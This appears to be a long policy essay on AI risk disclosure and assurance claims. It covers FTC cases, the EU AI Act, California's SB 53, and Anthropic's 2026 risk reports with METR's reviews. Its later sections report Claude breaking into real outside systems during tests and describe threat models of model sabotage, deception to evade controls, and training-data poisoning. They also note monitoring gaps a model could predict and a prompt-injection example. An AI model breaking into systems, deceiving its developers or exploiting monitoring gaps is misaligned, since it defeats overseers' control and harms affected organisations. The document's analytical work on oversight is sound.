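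### Responsibility without a guarantee

One objection to narrow claims is that the retailer chose its suppliers and profits from them, while its customers had no say in the choice. OpenAI tells businesses that whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI benefits from that position because it sells models, but other bodies have reached similar conclusions. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024, as CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) recounts, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02.

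Customers also need to know about the whole system. If a woman's address reaches a violent former partner, she is in danger whichever layer failed. If every company vouches only for its own layer, perhaps nobody will check whether the layers work together. CoSAI itself warns that critical handoffs fail when no one oversees the full system.

The most serious objection is that narrow claims could help companies deflect blame. A company that vouches only for what it controls can reduce its obligations by controlling less. If the retailer outsourced its payments and its customer database as well, it would have almost nothing left to vouch for, but its careful wording could still make it seem honest.

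All three objections lose much of their force if responsibility for harm is kept separate from assurance that harm won't happen. The retailer could tell its customers:

> If our assistant gives your address to a stranger, we will help you and compensate you, whichever company's system failed. We can't promise this will never happen.

The first sentence, like the fire insurer's promise to pay, makes no prediction, so it doesn't conflict with the second. The retailer is responsible because it chose to use the assistant, but the assurance it can give depends on its evidence. If it outsourced the payments, it could vouch for less but would still owe its customers as much. CoSAI similarly says who is accountable for each component but leaves liability and penalties to laws and contracts.

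The retailer can also tell customers something more informative about the whole system than that it is "secure". It can test the complete assistant, including the parts it can't inspect, and publish the results with a date. It can also state the worst an attacker could do, because under the NCSC's rule this depends on the powers the retailer granted.

Narrow security claims can become an excuse, so a deployer has to state what its claims leave out. A retailer's claim that "We test our payment server every month" could be accurate but still misleading if the retailer failed to mention that its AI assistant could open every customer's record. A deployer also chooses its suppliers and the access it gives them, so it should be able to defend those choices.

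Separating responsibility from assurance works less well when money can't repair the harm, as with a leaked address. However carefully the retailer words its claims, it needs to remove the assistant's access to the records to prevent such harm.

### Enforcement against unsupported claims

A retailer that describes its limits honestly may lose customers to a rival that promises complete safety. Enforcement against unsupported claims reduces that disadvantage. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It expects companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, and it can treat a true statement as deceptive if the company leaves out something important.

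The FTC brought several such cases in late 2024 and early 2025:

- Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another.
- IntelliVision sold facial recognition software. According to the FTC, it lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or video.
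- GoDaddy, a web hosting company, advertised strong security. The FTC alleged that it had failed to take basic measures, such as properly monitoring its systems for attacks.
- Workado advertised a program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that tests on general text had found an accuracy of 53%, and that the program's model had been designed for academic writing.

All four companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Each case concerned the company's own product or service, so the cases support the need for evidence more directly than they support the argument about control. Workado's case also shows why a claim should state its conditions, because the company might have been able to defend a figure limited to academic writing.

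In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That order concerned what customers might do with the tool, not what Rytr claimed about it, so the reversal doesn't allow companies to make unsupported claims. California separately bans developers of the most advanced models from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

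### Three claims rewritten

Suppose the retailer's marketing department has written "Our AI assistant cannot be hacked". David C's account of prompt injection makes that indefensible. A better version would describe a control:

> A malicious message could trick our assistant. If that happens, our payment server will still reject any refund above $500. In November 2026 we tried 300 times to get a larger refund through the server, and it rejected every attempt.

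The tests support a failure rate below about 1% for attempts like those the staff made. The statement does not cover the daily cap, which would need its own test. If the retailer changes the server, it should update or withdraw the statement.

The department's next claim is "Your personal data is completely safe with us". No rewriting can rescue this one yet, because the retailer's register still lists exposed addresses as a known failure with no control. Publishing that entry would tell thieves where to look, and vaguer wording would hide a serious danger. The retailer has to restrict the assistant's access first. Once it has done so and tested the restriction, it could write:

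> Our assistant can open only the account you are signed in to. Anyone who has your password could see your details. The company that supplies our language model also processes the messages you send.

The third claim is "Powered by the world's safest AI". The retailer has no way to compare all the world's models, and a safe model could still be unsafe with the wrong permissions. It could say instead:

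> Another company supplies our language model and publishes its own safety tests, which we have not repeated. In November 2026 we checked 1,000 of our assistant's decisions and found five refunds that it should not have approved. We will repeat this check before we switch to a new version of the model.

The retailer can make that last promise only if its contract lets it stay on the old version until the check is finished. If the provider can update the model without warning, the retailer should say so and give the date of its latest check.

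## What the law requires to be disclosed, and what organisations disclose

The retailer could word its security claims as it liked, as long as they were true and not misleading. For some AI systems and companies, the law also specifies what a disclosure must contain. These requirements depend on the intended reader, because a fact one reader can act on may be useless to another.

### Four audiences

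Suppose, again, that a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and the program marks down older people. At least four audiences have a reason to know about this:

- Business customers, here the employers that buy the program, decide whether to use it and how. They need error rates for different groups, the conditions under which those rates hold, and a way to catch mistakes.
- The people affected are the applicants. A rejected applicant needs to know that a program ranked her, how much its score counted and how to challenge the result. The program's average accuracy is of little use to her.
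- Regulators can investigate, fine a company or order changes. They need the test results themselves, since nobody can check a summary without the evidence behind it, and they need to hear about serious incidents quickly.
- The public includes journalists, researchers, investors and voters, who can compare companies and press for new rules. They need figures that different companies calculate in the same way.

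A company that writes one document for all four will probably make it too vague for the regulator and too long for the applicant.

### What Article 13 gives the deployer

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is about business customers. Like Article 9, it covers high-risk systems and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". In the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must include:

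- the system's purpose, and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use or under reasonably foreseeable misuse
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
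- the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs and its expected lifetime.

A useful instruction for the ranking program, which an employer could follow on the day it installed the program, might read: "In our tests, applicants over 50 were 30% less likely to reach the shortlist than younger applicants with the same qualifications. The gap was larger when CVs included graduation dates. Remove these dates, and have a recruiter read every rejected application from someone with the required qualifications."

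A provider could also meet much of Article 13 with a long list of circumstances that "may" cause harm. The article doesn't require it to state how likely each one is, how bad the result could be, or which protections it considered and rejected. An employer reading twenty unranked warnings wouldn't know which to deal with first. The provider also decides when figures for particular groups are "appropriate", although it would struggle to argue that age is irrelevant to a hiring program.

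Sometimes the provider doesn't have the facts either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for recruitment systems built on another company's language model. They have tried the checklist only on a simplified example. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for complying with the Act, but the model's supplier holds much of the technical information the provider needs. If the supplier withholds it, the employer may struggle to oversee the system, and applicants bear the consequences. A provider in this position should at least state in the instructions that its supplier has not provided the information, so that the employer can ask about it.

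Applicants receive less information than employers do. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, providers must design systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, according to the European Commission. Article 50 doesn't require providers to tell them what the AI gets wrong. Under Article 86, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer must also explain, on request, the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects someone and harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation could help a rejected applicant appeal, but she receives it only after the decision.

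### California's law for the largest developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers far fewer companies and much larger harms. The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A retailer, bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties under these provisions.

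The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

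The words "single incident" could exclude large losses that are spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $900,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the losses would total $9 billion. But none of the thefts would come close to the threshold if each counted as a separate incident.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its unreleased model weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside assessors were involved.

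Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

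SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but a developer that called a risk "low" when its own tests suggested otherwise could break the law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

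New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A developer can't assume that a report written for California will satisfy New York or Illinois.

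### Who checks the disclosures

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

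California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have been required from 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, to address opponents' concerns. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group and was arguing against copying the law nationally, so it had a reason to dwell on the weaknesses, but the removal of the audit requirement supports its point.

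Singer and colleagues are more favourable to SB 53 and call it a critical first step. They think much depends on choices California has yet to make, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also say the state needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One writer has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and one of their advisers now works at OpenAI. They know the subject well, but their new employers have a stake in the law, since Anthropic and OpenAI must comply with it and the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports.

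Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. If a break-in injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

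Britain has no comparable law. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including inadequate redress and the lack of mandatory incident reporting and independent checks on safety claims (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation, but the committee points out that this doesn't guarantee developers will disclose incidents.

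### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors can ask for records that customers never see. In April 2026, three US supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore cover an older statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a generative AI chatbot that answers customers' questions.

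Under the footnote that excludes chatbots, banks should still use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act on legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The OCC, one of the three agencies, has since partly filled the gap. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, it promised to ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI. Its later framework for examiners covers these systems, with components on testing, documentation and reporting. The OCC describes its suggested controls as illustrative and expects to keep revising them, so two examiners could reasonably ask similar banks for different evidence.

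### What 9,821 annual reports contain

British companies have to describe their principal risks to investors in their annual reports. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined what 9,821 reports, published by 1,362 UK listed companies since 2020, said about AI. They found 24,189 passages mentioning AI through a keyword search, then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label each one as describing the company's use of AI, a risk, a supplier, an actual harm or AI in general.

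The model also rated each risk passage. A "boilerplate" passage could appear in almost any company's report, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A "moderate" passage names an area of risk, such as regulation, but doesn't explain how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. A "substantive" passage explains how the harm would happen and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, such as a statement that the company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act by a stated date.

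| Year of publication | Reports that mention AI risk | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 67 of them were rated substantive. Most of the rest were rated moderate rather than boilerplate. The number of reports mentioning AI risk and the number rated substantive both grew roughly fifteenfold, so companies have not become vaguer over time. Since 2023, about one in ten of the reports that mention AI risk has been substantive.

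AI risk appeared in 68.6% of reports from the FTSE 100, the largest listed companies, but in only 6.4% of those from AIM, London's market for smaller ones. AIM has lighter governance rules, and its companies also mentioned AI less in general. In the United States, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their annual filings rose from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. Jaworski and Sutton note that those companies, too, gave mostly generic accounts of how they reduce the risk.

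Hardly any company disclosed harm caused by AI. The model flagged passages in seven of 9,821 reports as describing actual AI-caused incidents. The researchers read those passages and found that only four of the seven reports described a real incident.

### What the percentages can show

Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that one person had labelled. It found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. This is good enough to establish that mentions of AI risk have risen steeply. The check somewhat favoured the model, though, because the researchers reviewed the human labels only where the model disagreed with them, and sometimes sided with the model. The passages came from 15 large companies' reports, so the model's accuracy on AIM reports is unknown.

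The 4.3% figure is less certain. The main validation scores cover what a passage is about, not how substantive it is, and the researchers describe the substance rating as approximate. Each report also gets whichever rating most of its risk passages received, so a report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones counts as moderate. The share of reports with at least some substantive disclosure could therefore be higher than 4.3%.

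The check couldn't measure how many incidents of harm the model would miss, because none of the 474 passages described a real one. Incidents are also unlikely to appear in annual reports, since a company may settle a customer's complaint without considering it important enough to report to shareholders. Four reports in six years is therefore weak evidence of how often AI causes harm, but it shows that an outsider can't learn this from annual reports.

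The study also does not measure how well companies manage AI. A detailed passage may reflect better lawyers rather than better controls, and a company with excellent controls may prefer not to describe them. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that annual reports may encourage cautious language, that boards may not yet have much to report, that some companies mention AI mainly to reassure regulators, and that others stay vague to avoid liability. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their material internal controls worked, which may help separate these explanations. If their passages on AI remain vague after that, a lack of information will be a less convincing explanation.

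### Reasons to withhold

Some vagueness is justified. Suppose the ranking program has a second flaw that lets an applicant reach the top of the list by hiding a certain sentence in white text on a CV. Publishing the sentence would immediately help cheats. The provider should instead tell employers privately, so that they can strip hidden text, and publish the details once it has fixed the program. This doesn't justify vagueness about the bias against older applicants, because nobody could use that information to attack the system.

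Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding error rates. A rival could copy the provider's ranking method, which may have taken years to develop, from a full description, but not from the error rate for applicants over 50. The rival could hurt the provider by using that figure in its advertising, but buyers are supposed to be able to compare products.

Companies also fear that their disclosures will be used against them in court. A rejected applicant's lawyer, for example, would certainly want to see the provider's figures on age. The fear is reasonable, and it probably leads to many moderate passages in annual reports, but it is a poor reason for silence because the applicant may well have a valid claim. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid lawsuits.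 The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith is a better answer to the fear because it protects honest companies without hiding the facts.

A company with a good reason to withhold something can still disclose part of it, or disclose it to fewer people:

| Method | Who gets the full information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the passage and state the reason | Nobody outside, unless an investigator obtains the original | The company decides what to remove |
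| Report it confidentially to a regulator | Officials | The public can't tell whether they acted on it |
| Tell business customers under a confidentiality agreement | Deployers | The people affected learn nothing |
| Publish after the problem is fixed | Everyone, eventually | People remain exposed without knowing it, perhaps for a long time |

California combines the first two methods. A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe the nature of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the original for five years. Readers learn much more about the remaining risk from a specific reason, such as "We removed two paragraphs about a way around our biology filter that we have not yet fixed", than from "removed for security reasons". They still have to take even a specific reason on trust, as with the redactions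 in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, unless someone independent can read both the redacted and unredacted versions.

Confidential reporting suits details that would help an attacker, as long as the regulator has the staff to read the reports and the power to respond. It shouldn't replace public disclosure altogether. In most cases a company can publish what kind of failure occurred, who was affected and whether it has fixed the problem, and share the steps for reproducing the failure only with the regulator.

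### Warnings that people cannot act on

Disclosure can also shift the burden of dealing with a risk onto the reader. An employer that learns of the ranking program's bias can check the results by hand, demand a fix or buy another product. An applicant who reads the same warning can only give up the chance of the job or apply and risk being ranked unfairly. If the employer treated her application as consent to that risk, it would be shifting responsibility for its own problem onto her.

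Before relying on a warning, an organisation should therefore name the action it expects from the reader and check that the reader can take it in time and without undue burden. "You can ask for a person to review your application, and this won't delay it" meets this standard if enough reviewers are available. A warning that offers no such action, like "Our software may contain biases", leaves the residual risk unchanged.

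An applicant who can't protect herself might still pass such a warning to a union, a journalist or a lawyer, who could compare it with other applicants' experiences and put pressure on the employer. The employer should therefore publish the warning, even if it worries applicants who can't protect themselves, and should pay for the manual checks itself.

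## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the gap they missed

In 2026 Anthropic assessed its residual risk, discovered that the assessment was wrong and published a correction, a process outsiders rarely see. In February the company rated the risk of its models helping someone obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August it disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons help had not run on some of its own platforms for 11 months, and it raised the February rating to "low".

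### What the two reports cover

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and takes account of safeguards as well as what the models can do. It therefore rates residual risk, in four categories:

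| Category | The danger | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, such as the results of safety research | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power, or to help a model with dangerous goals | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain one | Very low but not negligible |
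| New types of chemical and biological weapons | A better-resourced group creates one that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each category, Anthropic considers how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A company that reported only the added risk could look safe just because its competitors were equally dangerous.

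The February report leaves out less than catastrophic harms, which Anthropic addresses through its usage policy and other research. The report uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, and separate documents address the definition in California's SB 53. One appendix is fully redacted.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the position as of 15 July. It treats both kinds of weapon in one section and replaces "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings". It also covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than any Anthropic was selling at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks are still not a category of their own. The misalignment section excludes risks from future models, except where current models could corrupt them, and it excludes honest mistakes. The February report had counted "innocent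 mistakes" as a possible cause of sabotage, so the two reports' ratings cover slightly different risks.

Anthropic also rewrote two of its thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new types of weapon. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might have met the old threshold. The company says they may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

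### A division that is true by definition

Misalignment, in general, means that a model acts against its intended values. Anthropic's definition also includes hidden reasoning that could influence an answer, even if the answer looks harmless. The August report separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from two unknown kinds: "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up in a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in narrower conditions that testers could miss. It then divides the risk from each kind into three factors:

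Expected unmitigated harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

This equation is true of every AI system by definition. The unmitigated share is the harm that gets past the safeguards divided by the harm there would have been without them, so multiplying that share by the harm without safeguards gives back the harm that gets past them. The equation alone therefore can't predict how much harm will get past a system's safeguards.

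Suppose one analyst puts the probability at 1%, the harm at 1,000 units and the unmitigated share at 10%, which gives an expected harm of 1 unit. A second analyst agrees about the harm but puts the probability at 5% and the unmitigated share at 60%, which gives 30 units. Both have used the equation correctly, and only evidence about the model and its safeguards could show which is closer to the truth. thezvi calls the division an "accounting identity" and doubts that anyone knows how to measure its terms.

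Anthropic states its main claims about the factors in words, not numbers. It calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", for example, and says catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The evidence for the first claim includes experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Any weakness in that evidence also weakens the rating, even if the equation is sound.

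The third factor is especially easy to get wrong because it measures harm, not incidents. If nine small incidents would each cause 1 unit of harm and one large incident would cause 91, safeguards that stopped only the small ones would prevent 90% of incidents but leave 91% of the harm.

The factors also depend on one another. thezvi accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely but rejects the claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from it. If a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, the company's detection methods would already have failed. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its claims would similarly fail together if its models were much better at acting covertly than it believes.

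Dividing the risk this way is still useful because it shows exactly where thezvi and Anthropic disagree. But the total could leave out some harm even if every factor were right. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of its priority pathways. The total doesn't include harm by other routes. Anthropic argues separately that its list is sufficient, and thezvi disagrees.

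### The filters that did not run

The August report's discussion of weapons shows what can happen when a list is incomplete. Through human-feedback platforms, Anthropic pays people to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses the results in training. In May 2025 it began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

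A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers received no warning. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a weapon. The February report had listed "manual vetting" of users exempt from the filters among Anthropic's protections. These workers were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them.

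Anthropic later ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the 11 months. The Next Web gives the results:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which people deliberately tested the model with harmful requests | 378 |
| Others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 others and a random 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

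The search makes a disaster look unlikely, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations. The sample is also small, so even if none of the 30 showed misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 could have, at 95% confidence. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, including a job testing the model with harmful requests. Such a person would have been hardest to spot in the test transcripts, so staff should ideally have read all of them.

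The same platforms had another failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters that block requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

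### How a valid argument led to the wrong rating

In simplified form, the February rating for known types of weapon depended on an argument like this:

1. The list includes every important route by which someone could get weapons help from Anthropic's models.
2. The combined risk from the routes on the list is very low.
3. The overall risk is therefore very low.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise may well have been true, but the first was false. The February report, as Anthropic now writes, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". More tests of the filters would not have revealed the mistake, because the filters could work perfectly wherever they ran and still not run on the platforms. A risk register would have listed the platforms as an unexamined part of the system and the filters elsewhere as a tested control.

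Finding one omission is also a reason to suspect others. Anthropic writes that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An organisation can look for such omissions by checking its list against records kept for another purpose. For example, Anthropic could have compared the number of requests its models answered with the number its filters examined. The difference would have included legitimate exemptions, but 133 million unexplained exchanges might have prompted someone to ask where they came from.

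Anthropic also had an incomplete list of cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic had found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

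The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the initial filter flagged, and the search found no other case as serious as the four. This is stronger evidence than the earlier scan because it relied much less on people correctly guessing where the problem would be.

### Why the misalignment rating also rose

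Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", for a different reason. It cited recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The higher rating reflects doubt about whether those arguments are reliable.

It can be reasonable to raise a rating without finding a specific mistake. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the true risk is 1 in 50. The overall risk is then:

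99% × 0.01% + 1% × 2% ≈ 0.03%

That is three times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The incidents gave Anthropic reason to take that possibility more seriously because they showed that the company could overlook important behaviour by its own models.

thezvi agrees with the increase but denies that the arguments ever supported "very low". One of Anthropic's claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a flaw that an insider plants in a model, is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low" too. Anthropic could reply that "very low" referred only to misalignment that arises without anyone intending it, but a reader who saw only the headline rating would not know that. thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium", while conceding that nobody has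 strictly defined these words.

### What METR's reviews found

METR reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had adequately supported this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

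METR agreed with the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. METR also had non-public material, some of it from its March review of a separate report on sabotage. METR says that for that review, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response to its criticisms.

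In October, METR published its assessment of the August misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

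For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The monitoring covers only part of the company's internal use of Claude, and a model could in principle predict some of the gaps.

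Later reviews would have better terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation.

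Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it made the threshold look further away than the private estimate did.

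Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR discloses in its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, since the report is partly about the danger of AI progress becoming too fast, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. METR was allowed to describe in general terms which important evidence it had to leave out. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to see it.

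None of the three reviews covered the weapons section, where Anthropic had corrected its rating. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

### Doubts about METR's independence

Some critics think that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison for four main reasons:

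- Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and the two groups share a research centre. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has also received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
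- Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

The fourth objection is the hardest to answer. The October terms removed the veto, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them. The funding argument is weaker, because Gyges suspects the grant-maker intended the $10 million for METR but admits having no proof.

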